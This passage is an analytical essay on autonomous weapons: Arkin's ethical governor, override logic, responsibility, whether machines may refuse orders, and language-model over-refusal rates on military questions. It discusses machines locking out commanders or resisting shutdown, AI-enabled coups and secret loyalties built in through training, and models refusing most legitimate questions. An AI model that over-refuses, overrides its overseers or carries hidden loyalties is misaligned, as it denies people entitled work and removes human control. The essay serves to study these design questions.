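| Stay in the permitted area | Position | Yes, if navigation is separate and reliable |
| Make no more than four attacks between 14:00 and 16:00 | Clock and counter | Yes |
| Keep the weapon unarmed until authorised | State of the arming switch and a valid code | Yes |
| Do not attack civilians | A judgement about who is there | Only with a second system that can also misjudge |
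| Do not attack people who are surrendering | A judgement about what they intend | Only with a second system that can also misjudge |

A monitor could enforce the measurable limits however badly the targeting software performed. It would prevent arming by holding the arming switch open outside the area, before 14:00, after 16:00 and after the fourth attack. But it could not correct a badly chosen area, and it would have allowed an attack on the refugee column.

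Suppose the designers require the monitor to block attacks on civilians. If the monitor relies on the targeting software's classifications, it will repeat every classification mistake, such as labelling a tractor as a tank.

A second classifier with a different sensor would be better. If each classifier misses 10 per cent of civilians and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1 per cent. But if half of each one's misses happen because smoke or a tarpaulin hides people from both sensors, both miss just over 5 per cent. The second classifier may still be worth having, but it can't guarantee that no civilian will be missed.

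Sha and colleagues assumed that a monitor can observe the state of what it controls. A monitor can observe an aircraft's altitude, but not whether a person is a civilian, and a soldier's decision to surrender may become visible only when he raises his hands. Anyone who tries to write the laws of war into code faces the same difficulty.

The backup is easier for a weapon than for an aircraft, because a jet needs room to turn, while a weapon can almost always hold fire up to the moment of release. However, there is no reliable signal for when to use the backup. A monitor that withheld fire whenever it could not rule out civilians would protect many of them, but it would also block lawful attacks whenever the view was poor.

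Research on extending runtime assurance from single manoeuvres to whole missions has so far covered only conditions that instruments can measure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, checks whether a command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

Designers can sometimes replace a judgement with a measurement. A monitor cannot reliably recognise a hospital, but it can reject any aim point within 500 m of a hospital on a stored list. That rule works even if the targeting software labels the building a barracks. It does not protect a field hospital that opened in a school after somebody loaded the list.

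## Can the laws of war be written into a weapon?

With a stored list of hospitals, software can check one rule of war by measuring distance. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues demonstrated a more ambitious system, the ethical governor. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it blocks the attack unless coded laws of war and rules of engagement allow it. The name refers to James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe bounds. The ethical governor works like a runtime assurance monitor, except that it also has to enforce limits that instruments cannot measure, such as a ban on attacking people who have surrendered.

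### The tests an attack must pass

The governor has four inputs. The attack software sends it a proposed action. The robot's sensors and recognition software label each object, for example as a combatant, and give each label a certainty score. A database supplies the rules, and a military network can add intelligence from elsewhere.

Each rule is either a prohibition, which forbids an attack (for example, on a hospital or outside the mission's boundaries), or an obligation, which requires one (for example, "Enemy convoys must be engaged"). Rules from the laws of war stay in the database from one mission to the next, and it takes two people to change them. Rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a temporary store.

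A rule has a plain description for people and a logical form for the machine. The logical form of the prohibition that protects cultural property is

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark.

"Discriminated" means that the software has identified the target with enough certainty. If both statements are true, the prohibition applies.

Before the governor evaluates any attack, someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. The governor then applies four tests to each proposed attack.

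1. The certainty of the target's label, λ, must reach a threshold, τ, that people set before the mission. If it falls short, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.
2. Every active prohibition must be clear. A single one that applies will block the attack, whatever the obligations require.
3. At least one active obligation must apply.
4. A search must find a weapon and a release position that would cause a tolerable amount of harm.

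If a rule blocks an attack, the governor reports which one, and the robot carries on with its mission. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot is supposed to notify friendly forces so that they can take the target prisoner.

Under the third test, the lawfulness of a target is not enough to justify an attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot should attack only where its orders require it, partly because a specific instruction makes it easier to establish who is responsible.

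Missing information can prevent an attack if it concerns an obligation, or allow one if it concerns a prohibition. If nobody enters the obligation to attack convoys, the robot does not attack them. But if a hospital is missing from the robot's data, the prohibition on attacking it is not triggered and the attack can go ahead.

### Calculating proportionality

The laws of war prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The governor replaces this comparison with a table. A person rates the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5, and the table gives the most collateral damage the robot is allowed to cause.

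| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

At level 5 the table imposes no limit, so only the prohibitions protect civilians. Arkin's group made up these values for the demonstration.

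The search starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every release position that would work, rejects those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate of deaths and damage. If that estimate exceeds the limit in the table, the search moves to a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the robot does not attack.

### A cemetery and a convoy

The group tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. They set the attack software to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor would have attacks to block. Military necessity was at level 2, which allows low collateral damage.

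In the first simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers were inside a zone where the drone was allowed to attack, and it had identified them with enough certainty. But the software classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack. The programmers knew in advance which answer they wanted because the scenario came from a September 2006 news report about American forces that declined to bomb a Taliban funeral.

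In the second, harder simulation, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The rules required attacks on convoys and did not prohibit attacking this one. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital, which the laws of war forbid, or the apartment building, where the harm would have been too great. It then found a position for releasing a GBU-12 bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It classed this as low collateral damage and allowed the attack.

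The programmers forbade attacks on anything close to cultural property, such as a grave, so soldiers near one were safe. They protected the hospital only from damage, so a convoy near it could still be attacked.

In the group's invented figures, a GBU-12 bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and could hurt civilians within 20 feet. If each missile's chance is independent, four Hellfires would have about a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of destroying the convoy and would probably spare the taxi. The search did not evaluate this option, because it stops at the first weapon whose harm is tolerable.

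Arkin's group meant the search to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that soldiers must try to reduce harm to civilians, even at some sacrifice to themselves. That principle raises the question of whether to accept a 31-point drop in the chance of success to spare the people in the taxi. A search that compared all the weapons before choosing one could at least present that choice to a commander.

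Both demonstrations ran in a simulator and used hypothetical weapon values. They show that the program applied its rules as written when it received correct information. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin called the work "baby-steps" towards his goal and far from a system an army could use.

### Signing for the mission

A second program, the responsibility advisor, is for the people who send the robot out. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of their last training, and picks a mission that a commander has approved. The screen shows the mission's obligations one at a time, with plain explanations and related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept each one. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

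Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility to the operator, who has to accept it, and also to the officers who write the rules of engagement and the people who translate those rules into code.

The team tried the advisor on two missions, the cemetery and one taken from a video in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man. An experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the advisor displayed the relevant rules both times. The trial did not measure whether seeing the rules makes users more likely to follow them, which Arkin and colleagues left to later experiments. An operator who accepts an obligation has seen it on a screen, but someone in a hurry can tick the boxes without thinking about them.

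### A stop order that turns into permission

The advisor also manages overrides during the mission. One person can stop an attack without giving a reason, but overriding a prohibition requires two people to each enter a code, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must also read and acknowledge every rule the attack would break, and the system notifies higher authorities. Communications of the ACM reports that Arkin hoped the message to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks.

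Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise not to let the operator override prohibitions, so that the system can err only by not firing. But their design includes this override, and they use a table to combine it with the governor's output.

| Row | Governor | Operator override | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire | The block stands |
| 2 | Do not fire | On | Can fire | People overrule the block |
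| 3 | Fire | Off | Can fire | The attack goes ahead |
| 4 | Fire | On | Cannot fire | The operator stops the attack |

This is an "exclusive or": the weapon can fire if the governor permits it or the override is on, but not both. The override therefore reverses the governor's decision, so it doesn't always stop the weapon from firing.

That is dangerous if the governor's output changes while the override is on. Suppose the drone is about to attack a convoy on an open road, and the operator stops it because something looks wrong. The convoy then pulls up beside a hospital, and the governor switches to "do not fire". If the override is still on, row 4 becomes row 2 and the weapon can fire, even though the operator opposes the attack and the governor prohibits it. One person's stop order has also become an override that should have required two people.

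This sequence is an inference from Arkin and colleagues' table; they neither discuss it nor observed it in the prototype. Programmers could prevent it by cancelling the override whenever the governor's output changes. But that would also cancel the operator's stop order, so the attack could resume if the convoy drove away from the hospital.

A better repair is to give the stop order its own input, a hold:

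can fire = (governor permits OR two people authorise) AND NOT hold.

| Moment | Governor | Operator's stop order | Result in the original table | Result with a separate hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy on open road | Fire | Off | Can fire | Can fire |
| Operator stops the attack | Fire | On | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| Convoy stops by the hospital | Do not fire | On | **Can fire** | Cannot fire |
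| Convoy drives on | Fire | On | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |

One person can set the hold, and it stays on until somebody deliberately releases it. The two-person authorisation should apply to a single target and expire after a short time. Otherwise it could carry over to the next target that the governor would protect.

### Can the robot recognise who is protected?

The governor depends on its recognition software, and Arkin's group simply assumed that accurate recognition would eventually be possible. That assumption is the weakest technical point in both the governor's design and the Naval Postgraduate School's mission plans.

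In *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Noto La Diega (2018) repeats an example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine might interpret this as someone running towards two armed people. He also points out that many fighters no longer wear uniforms.

Arkin replies that a soldier who waits to see whether a stranger is armed may be shot, but a robot can hold fire because it does not need to protect itself. He also expects robots to have better sensors than human eyes and software free of fear, anger and the kind of fixed belief that misled the crew of the *Vincennes*.

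A robot can wait before firing, but its certainty figures can be wrong, and, as with Patriot, mistakes make up a larger share of attacks where real targets are rare. Suppose the recognition software correctly labels 95 per cent of fighters and mistakes 1 per cent of civilians for fighters. On a desert road with 20 fighters and 10 civilians, it will mark about 19 fighters and almost never a civilian. In a market with the same 20 fighters and 1,000 civilians, it will also mark about 10 civilians, so roughly one in three of the people it marks will be a civilian.

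The calculation supports limiting the idea to narrow situations in wars between states, as Arkin himself did. He did not propose it for the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time, and he called recognizing people who are out of the fight a profound technical challenge. Noto La Diega answers that even an empty desert can change, for instance if lost and wounded soldiers turn up. He also objects that a robot which holds fire whenever it is in doubt would be much less useful. That is a real drawback, but a commander might reasonably accept it.

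### Can proportionality be calculated?

Once someone has decided that a convoy is worth attacking, the governor's search is suited to choosing a release position, because a computer can compare thousands of them faster than an officer can. It is much less clear how a computer could decide how many bystander deaths the attack would justify.

Noto La Diega imagines a programmer writing a rule that allows an attack if fewer than ten children are near a terrorist. He doubts that anyone has the standing to decide once and for all that nine children's deaths are acceptable, and argues that commanders have to weigh proportionality case by case.

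Arkin generally answers that robots should be compared with human soldiers, not held to perfection. Soldiers commit atrocities because they want revenge, are afraid, lack experience or have unclear orders. He argues that if robots obeyed the laws of war more reliably, using them would save civilians and might even be a moral duty.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who demands a flawless machine, but it needs evidence that robots do better, which the simulations could not provide. It also leaves open where the numbers come from. A person, not the governor, rates the target's value from 1 to 5, and other people decide what counts as "low" damage. Like a weapons control status, the rating is someone's responsibility but stays in force until somebody changes it, even if half the convoy has surrendered.

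### Who would be answerable?

Arkin's design was partly a response to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who in *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the aircraft makes the decision itself.

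Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's killings, and finds none of them satisfactory. The more a machine acts on its own reasons, the less fair it seems to blame the people who built it or sent it. But it is hard to see how the machine could be held responsible. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, because the enemy's life is worth at least that much, and a grieving family should be able to learn who was responsible and why. He concludes that it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon if nobody can fairly answer for its killings.

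Arkin disputes the description of the machine because his robots have no moral agency, so he thinks people are responsible for them as they are for other weapons. Arkin and colleagues add that the governor's rules are explicit, can be inspected by people, and do not change during a mission. Such a robot therefore could not decide for itself that prisoners are too expensive.

This deals with Sparrow's example better than with the more likely case of a mistake. Arkin and colleagues keep opaque machine learning out of the governor, but the recognition software that feeds it may well have learned from examples. If that software mistakes a white flag for a rifle, the cause of the deaths can still be unclear even if every rule in the governor is open to inspection. The operator will have accepted responsibility with no way to foresee the error.

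Others would divide the responsibility. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem. An inquiry could examine the people who maintained the map if the convoy's hospital was missing from it, whoever set the certainty threshold if it was reckless, and whoever accepted the software for service if it failed in ordinary fog.

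There would still be some deaths that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often an inquiry would find a person at fault.

An army could also make the commander liable for every unlawful killing by a robot, whether or not the commander was careless. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses this option, which guarantees that there is someone to punish. But Sparrow asked for someone who is justly responsible, and it isn't obvious that a careful officer is justly responsible for a killing caused by a hidden software fault. The essay argues that future robots might deserve punishment if they could respond to blame and correct their behaviour, though it accepts that such machines are a long way off.

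Sparrow returned to the debate with Arkin in *Robots and Respect*. He concluded that the theoretical case for considering autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

### Does the word "ethical" sell the weapon?

Noto La Diega calls artificial conscience a marketing ruse to make autonomous weapons acceptable and names Arkin's projects as the most relevant research. He argues that law and ethics are different systems, that programmers would choose a machine's values without democratic scrutiny, and that a machine with too many values would receive conflicting commands. He also thinks ethics depends on feelings, which machines lack.

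Most of these arguments apply more to the name than to the program. The governor mainly encodes military orders and treaty rules, which states negotiated in public. Its prohibitions always outrank its obligations, which settles conflicts between the two, and it can block a missile without having feelings. The argument about scrutiny is stronger, because the treaties set no minimum distance from a cemetery and no number of deaths that counts as "low". Somebody has to choose those figures, and an army might keep them secret.

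There is little sign that the Pentagon used the governor for marketing. According to Communications of the ACM, the Army gave Arkin $300,000 over three years, less than he had received for any earlier Defense Department project. He called the idea "a hard sell" and did not know whether the military intended to use the results. He also supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet international standards. But a word like "ethical" can still reassure people more than a simulation justifies, whatever the governor's inventors intended.

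### From building a conscience to measuring one

Recent designs leave more of the legal judgement to people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal interlock" that blocks any attack outside the mission plan. Software can inform the commander and the legal officer, but they still judge who is a legitimate target and whether the harm would be proportionate. This falls short of Arkin's hope for a robot that obeys the laws of war on its own, but the machine only has to enforce limits that people have already set. If communications fail, the interlock works from its last snapshot, so it can enforce an out-of-date plan.

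Civilian researchers have developed rules that can require an action as well as block one. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) builds on rules whose exceptions replace one duty with another. For example, a care robot might have to keep its distance from a person unless that person has fallen, in which case it must call for help.

The US military has funded work on measuring whether an autonomous weapon behaves acceptably. In January 2024 DARPA invited proposals for a programme called ASIMOV, after the science-fiction writer. The programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well a system copes with it, but does not build weapons or write their software. By December DARPA (2024) had awarded seven contracts. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the time, "We don’t know if what we’re trying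 to do is even possible". Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month programme in two phases.

DARPA also funded a test on a simulated drone, reported in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers work at Kitware, one of ASIMOV's seven contractors. The drone searched for military targets such as a mobile radar. The researchers varied its direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. They ran 215 configurations with 12 levels of difficulty.

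The drone classified enemies and bystanders well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even at low difficulty levels. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

Each condition in a scene has a difficulty rating, and the whole scene takes the lowest one. A scene with light rain but a low sun and a high-flying drone may therefore count as easy. This is a cautious way to credit success, but it can make a failure look worse than it was, because a scene rated easy may still be hard in other respects.

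Failing a test can also raise a system's score, so a buyer who looks only at the score could prefer the worse performance. In a worked example, a system passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and its score is the lowest of these, 30, with a confidence of 100 per cent. If it fails the test rated 30, that test no longer counts towards the score, which rises to 50, while the confidence falls to about 66 per cent.

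Many of the framework's ratings also measure how hard it is to see. In one example, finding an object is easy in an open field on a clear day and hard among clutter in the rain. But soldiers raising their hands in bright sunshine may present a harder moral problem than a tank in fog. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on language models that advise commanders, argues that benchmarks can reveal the models' tendencies but cannot settle what is lawful or who is responsible.

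The drone's failure near bystanders is still relevant to Arkin's governor, because the drone could generally recognise bystanders but lacked the restraint the governor was designed to add. A rule against marking any target within a set distance of a recognised civilian might have prevented many of these errors. Researchers could test this by running the same 215 configurations with and without the rule, and then again with recognition software that misses some civilians.

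## Should a military machine be able to refuse an order?

Some designs, such as the ethical governor, would let a weapon hold fire after its commander has ordered an attack. A conscience-free system instead carries out every properly authorised order without any legal or moral check of its own.

Suppose an officer orders a drone to fire on six men sitting in a field with their hands on their heads. They are prisoners, and the order is a crime. A drone that cannot refuse kills them, while one that can refuse may spare them. The officer then orders an attack on six men who are shooting at his platoon from behind a wall. The software wrongly classifies them as wounded, so the drone holds fire and two of his soldiers die. In both cases, the software can refuse without will or feelings by comparing the order with its rules and sensor data and withholding the attack if they conflict.

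A drone that cannot refuse orders on moral grounds leaves responsibility with people, because it attacks only under somebody's authority. It is also easier to predict, so commanders can rely on it when they plan, but an officer could also rely on it to kill prisoners.

### What soldiers may refuse

Armies do not want human soldiers to obey every order either. Under customary international law, every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, and a soldier who carries one out is criminally responsible if he knew or should have known that it was unlawful. The duty is limited to manifestly unlawful orders because most soldiers are not lawyers. They should recognise an order to shoot prisoners as a crime, but they do not have to make a full legal assessment of every order.

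*The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) compares nine countries and finds that they differ on which orders a soldier should disobey. American and British rules mainly separate lawful orders from unlawful ones. Canada describes a manifestly unlawful order as one that would shock the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person. A German soldier should also disobey an order that violates human dignity or is of no use for service.

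These differences affect real cases. In 2006 the American lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq because he believed the war was illegal. The court did not accept his argument, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A year earlier, a German court had relied on freedom of conscience to acquit a major who refused to work on a NATO computer project that might have supported the same war.

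A machine could not use the major's defence. In a talk summarised in the Markkula Center's *Can a machine have a conscience?*, the philosopher George Lucas said that a machine definitely cannot have one, though he thought engineers might be able to design a robot that complies with the laws of war. Grimal and Pollard list three reasons a person might refuse an order: to prevent a wrong, to follow their conscience, or to avoid harm to themselves. They think only the first applies to a machine. A machine's refusal therefore has to be justified by its results.

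The narrow duty to refuse orders that anyone would recognise as criminal is the easiest to transfer to a machine, but a machine's sensors may not reveal a crime that would be obvious to a person. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow gives the example of a warship holed below the waterline, whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat. It no longer threatens anyone, but on radar or infrared it may look like a working warship. A machine that cannot tell the difference might attack the sinking ship or, if its designers made it more cautious, refuse to attack a working one.

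Obedience can also protect people. The Lieber Code, the American army's rules of 1863, allowed an officer to kill a soldier on the spot for disobeying an order to stop committing a crime. A military machine should not be able to refuse an order to stop, even if it can refuse an order to attack.

### A precaution that can refuse

Grimal and Pollard base their case for refusal on a different duty, set out in Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and take all feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty customary law, which binds every state.

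Grimal and Pollard argue that if an army has a missile that can check for civilians just before it strikes, the commander will sometimes be legally obliged to use it, provided that doing so is feasible and would reduce the harm. There are exceptions. For example, a soldier with one ordinary grenade and one that can check for civilians may reasonably save the second for a crowded town ahead. But where the law does require a machine that can assess an attack, they say the machine must also be able to refuse to carry it out.

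The argument is weak where it moves from checking an attack to refusing it. A smoke alarm is a useful precaution even though it can't empty the building, and a missile's warning could serve the same purpose if it reached somebody in time to call off the attack. The argument for refusal is strongest when no warning can arrive in time, for instance when the link is down and the missile is ten seconds from a hospital. The argument also assumes that the check is accurate, since a commander has no duty to use one that mostly gives false alarms. Grimal and Pollard have in mind future systems with far better judgement.

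The proposed software tests each order in stages. It first confirms that the order is genuine. Three separate programs then check whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. A further stage compares the order with other treaties, military manuals and the rules of engagement. The checks keep running while the machine carries out the order, so an attack that passed at launch can fail later.

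### Soldiers who might not go along

An unlawful order to a human army has to pass through many people, and any of them may refuse. Suppose a general needs 500 soldiers to seize a parliament. If he can't tell how many would go along with it, he may not dare to give the order. If 500 armed robots could do the job and would obey whoever held the codes, he would need only the codes. A ruler who wanted to fire on protesters would have the same advantage.

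*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation anyone seizing power has needed until now. This is probably the best reason to want military machines that can refuse orders, because courts can punish an officer for an unlawful strike but may no longer be able to punish anyone after a successful coup.

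A machine that can refuse orders should not necessarily judge for itself who the lawful government is. In a coup, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and the machine may choose the wrong one. A general who controls the software updates could also remove the machine's ability to refuse before giving his order. Davidson and his co-authors also warn that somebody with access to a system's training could build in a secret loyalty. The machine might then refuse the lawful government's orders and obey the plotters.

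A lock would not require the machine to make political judgements. For example, armed robots could be unable to operate in the country's own cities until the defence ministry and a court had each entered a code. The lock would only have to check the codes, as permissive action links do on nuclear weapons. It would fail if the plotters held both codes or could rewrite the software that checks them. It might also delay the defence of a city during an invasion.

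### The case for obedience

In a democracy, elected civilians decide whether to fight and within what limits, and officers carry out lawful decisions even if they consider them unwise. Grimal and Pollard's design would weaken that arrangement by having the machine reject even a lawful order if it detects human error, such as an officer acting out of revenge. But an enemy tank remains a lawful target even if the officer who ordered the attack wants revenge. Software also probably could not identify his motive reliably.

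Grimal and Pollard's hardest example is an order to torture a prisoner. Under President George W. Bush, American officials tried to narrow the definition of torture to justify harsh interrogations. Grimal and Pollard argue that a robot should refuse such an order even if military manuals appear to allow it, because manuals may interpret treaties but not weaken them. That is a good answer for torture, which the treaty forbids in all circumstances, but proportionality leaves far more room for disagreement. A machine that rejected its own government's interpretation would have to apply someone else's, usually that of whoever wrote or trained the software.

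A company may state its limits openly in a contract, but values that a system acquires in training are harder to see. An army might not discover that its drones will not attack a certain kind of target until they fail to do so in battle. A commander can at least ask human soldiers beforehand what they would refuse to do, though they may not answer honestly.

An enemy who learns what makes a machine refuse an order can also use that as a defence. If drones will not attack vehicles marked with a red cross, the enemy can paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. This is illegal, and it can fool people too, but a human crew that sees shells being unloaded from one marked truck can change its mind about the next. Drones that all run the same software may keep making the same mistake until somebody updates it.

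A machine's ability to refuse orders complicates responsibility both when it refuses and when it obeys. If it wrongly refuses to defend a platoon, the commander gave the right order and the operator passed it on, so an inquiry has to turn to the people who wrote, tested and approved the software. If it carries out an unlawful attack, the commander may claim that the attack seemed lawful because the machine did not refuse. An army could make that claim less of a problem by stating in its rules that a machine's failure to refuse is never a defence.

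### Declining, asking, reporting and opposing

People use the word "refusal" for responses that give a machine very different amounts of power.

| Response | What the machine does | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to fire | Withholds its own weapon and gives the reason | A lawful attack does not happen, unless somebody uses another weapon |
| Asking for confirmation | Waits until the commander or another officer confirms the order | A lawful attack happens late |
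| Reporting to a higher authority | Sends the order and its objection to a superior or legal officer | The superior loses time, and the transmission may reveal the machine's position |
| Acting against the commander | Blocks the commander's other orders, locks people out or uses force against them | People lose control of their own forces |

Asking for confirmation is much more useful against honest mistakes than against deliberate crimes, because an officer who intends a crime will confirm the order. Grimal and Pollard suggest that their tests might have prevented the *Vincennes* from shooting down the Iranian airliner, because the software might have detected its civilian signal. A warning that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code would have come when the crew needed it. But the crew already had this information on their screens and might have dismissed the warning too.

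A machine could report an unlawful order to a superior, bypassing the officer who gave it. Lucas describes a robotic submarine on a reconnaissance mission that meets warships which might attack it. Human commanders in that position often have to contact their superiors before using force, and he expects robots to have no more authority than they do. But transmitting may reveal the submarine's presence. Reporting also fails if the superior gave the unlawful order.

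Grimal and Pollard instead divide refusal into three types. In passive refusal, the machine alerts the person who gave the order to the problem and lets them give a similar order again. In active refusal, it rejects the order at once but still accepts similar ones. In preventative refusal, it also stops anyone from issuing similar orders in future.

They apply these options to a nuclear launch order that reaches a submarine shortly before all communications fail. They conclude that passive refusal is best, so the machine would give the captain "a word of caution" and leave the decision to people. The always/never dilemma applies to a machine that can refuse, as it does to any other lock. An unlawful order would do the most damage in this case, but a mistaken veto could also be disastrous, because an enemy who expected software to block retaliation would be less deterred from attacking.

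A military can let a machine refuse to fire without letting it act against its commander. Similarly, a soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners does not gain the authority to arrest the colonel. A drone can refuse by leaving its weapon unarmed, but to oppose a commander it needs some way to block other people's orders, resist being switched off or use force. Engineers can leave those powers out by giving the software that checks orders a single output, a signal that withholds fire, so that it cannot lock anyone out however it assesses an order.

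A machine whose judgement is good enough to stop its own weapon should not automatically be trusted to stop the commander's next attempt as well, because a wrong judgement does more damage in the second case. If a drone wrongly refuses to fire, the commander can still call for artillery, but he may have no alternative if it wrongly locks him out.

A machine should not refuse orders preventatively, because that removes a commander's authority over orders that nobody has given yet. Grimal and Pollard also raise the possibility of a machine that acts as a military police officer, which would need rules on using force to arrest friendly soldiers. Refusing an order can be dangerous, as can a false order to stop.

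### When does refusal pay?

Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful. The machine catches 80 per cent of the unlawful orders but also wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the lawful ones. These figures are invented. Out of 100,000 orders:

- 100 are unlawful. The machine refuses 80 and carries out 20.
- 99,900 are lawful. The machine wrongly refuses 1,998.

The army therefore loses 1,998 lawful actions to stop 80 unlawful attacks, or about 25 for each attack stopped. Letting the machine refuse is worthwhile only if an unlawful attack does, on average, more than about 25 times as much harm as a wrongly refused order.

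In general, let *p* be the share of orders that are unlawful, *c* the share of those that the machine catches and *f* the share of lawful orders it wrongly refuses. Refusal pays when

cost of an unlawful attack ÷ cost of a wrongly refused order > (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ *pc*.

| Unlawful orders | Caught | Lawful orders wrongly refused | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 2% | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 0.2% | 2.5 |
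| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 2% | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 2% | 250 |
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 2% | 0.025 |

Whether 25 is a high bar depends on the order. Killing a family is easily more than 25 times as bad as failing to hit a supply truck, but it is not 25 times as bad as losing a ship and its crew to a missile. As with human approval, this suggests letting machines refuse orders for attacks that can wait, but not for last-second defence.

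The last row could represent a coup, in which half the orders are unlawful. The same machine would then be worth having even if a wrongly refused order did almost 40 times as much harm as an unlawful attack. A disciplined army would accept many mistaken refusals in ordinary years to have that protection during a coup. The average over ordinary orders leaves out this benefit.

The calculation also treats each refusal as a separate event. Two hundred mistaken refusals spread over a year might do little harm, but the army could lose a battle if one software fault makes two hundred drones refuse in the same hour. An enemy can cause such a cluster deliberately, so the 2 per cent measured in peacetime may be far too low for war.

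Catching an unlawful order also doesn't always prevent the crime, because an officer whose drone refuses to attack a village can order artillery to do it. If that happened half the time, the machine would prevent 40 unlawful attacks instead of 80, and the break-even ratio would double to 50. Some officers, though, might never give the order if they knew the machine would refuse and keep a record, while others might learn to describe the village in words that pass the check.

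In the example, the machine refuses 2,078 orders, and only 80 of those refusals, or about 1 in 26, are justified. Commanders who see that record will come to regard a refusal as a malfunction. If they can override refusals, they will probably override the justified ones too.

The break-even ratio is much lower if the machine asks for confirmation instead of refusing. Suppose a needless question does one-fiftieth as much harm as a wrongly refused order, because it only delays the attack. The 1,998 needless questions then do as much harm as about 40 wrongly refused orders. If a second officer cancels half of the 80 unlawful orders that the machine questions, the ratio falls from 25 to about 1. If the question goes back to the officer who gave the order and he cancels only 8, the ratio is about 5. For attacks that can wait a minute, it is therefore better for the machine to ask first, and to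 ask someone other than the officer who gave the order.

### How often language models decline

Researchers have measured how often language models, the kind of AI that answers questions in text, refuse to answer. The tests don't involve weapons, but they show how much the refusal rate depends on the questions.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked 31 public models 221 questions. US Army veterans had written the questions to be realistic and common, but also likely to trigger a refusal. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 per cent (DeepSeek R1) to 98.2 per cent (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite), and 23 of the 31 models refused more than half the questions. The rate was 45.1 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus, 54.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 95.2 per cent for GPT 5.2. Newer models have since replaced several of these.

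The rates do not measure how often models would refuse a soldier in ordinary work, because the veterans chose difficult questions. The company behind the test, EdgeRunner AI, develops military models, so it has an interest in showing that public ones are unsuitable. Three language models rewrote the veterans' questions into 1,500 similar ones, and on these the refusal rates for the same 31 models fell to between 8.9 and 84.7 per cent.

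Some models neither answered nor openly refused. MiniMax M2 gave a vague reply or changed the subject 21.3 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8 per cent of the questions, probably because of a separate filter. In a weapon, such a failure would be worse than a clear refusal, because the operator could not tell whether the machine had refused the order or broken down.

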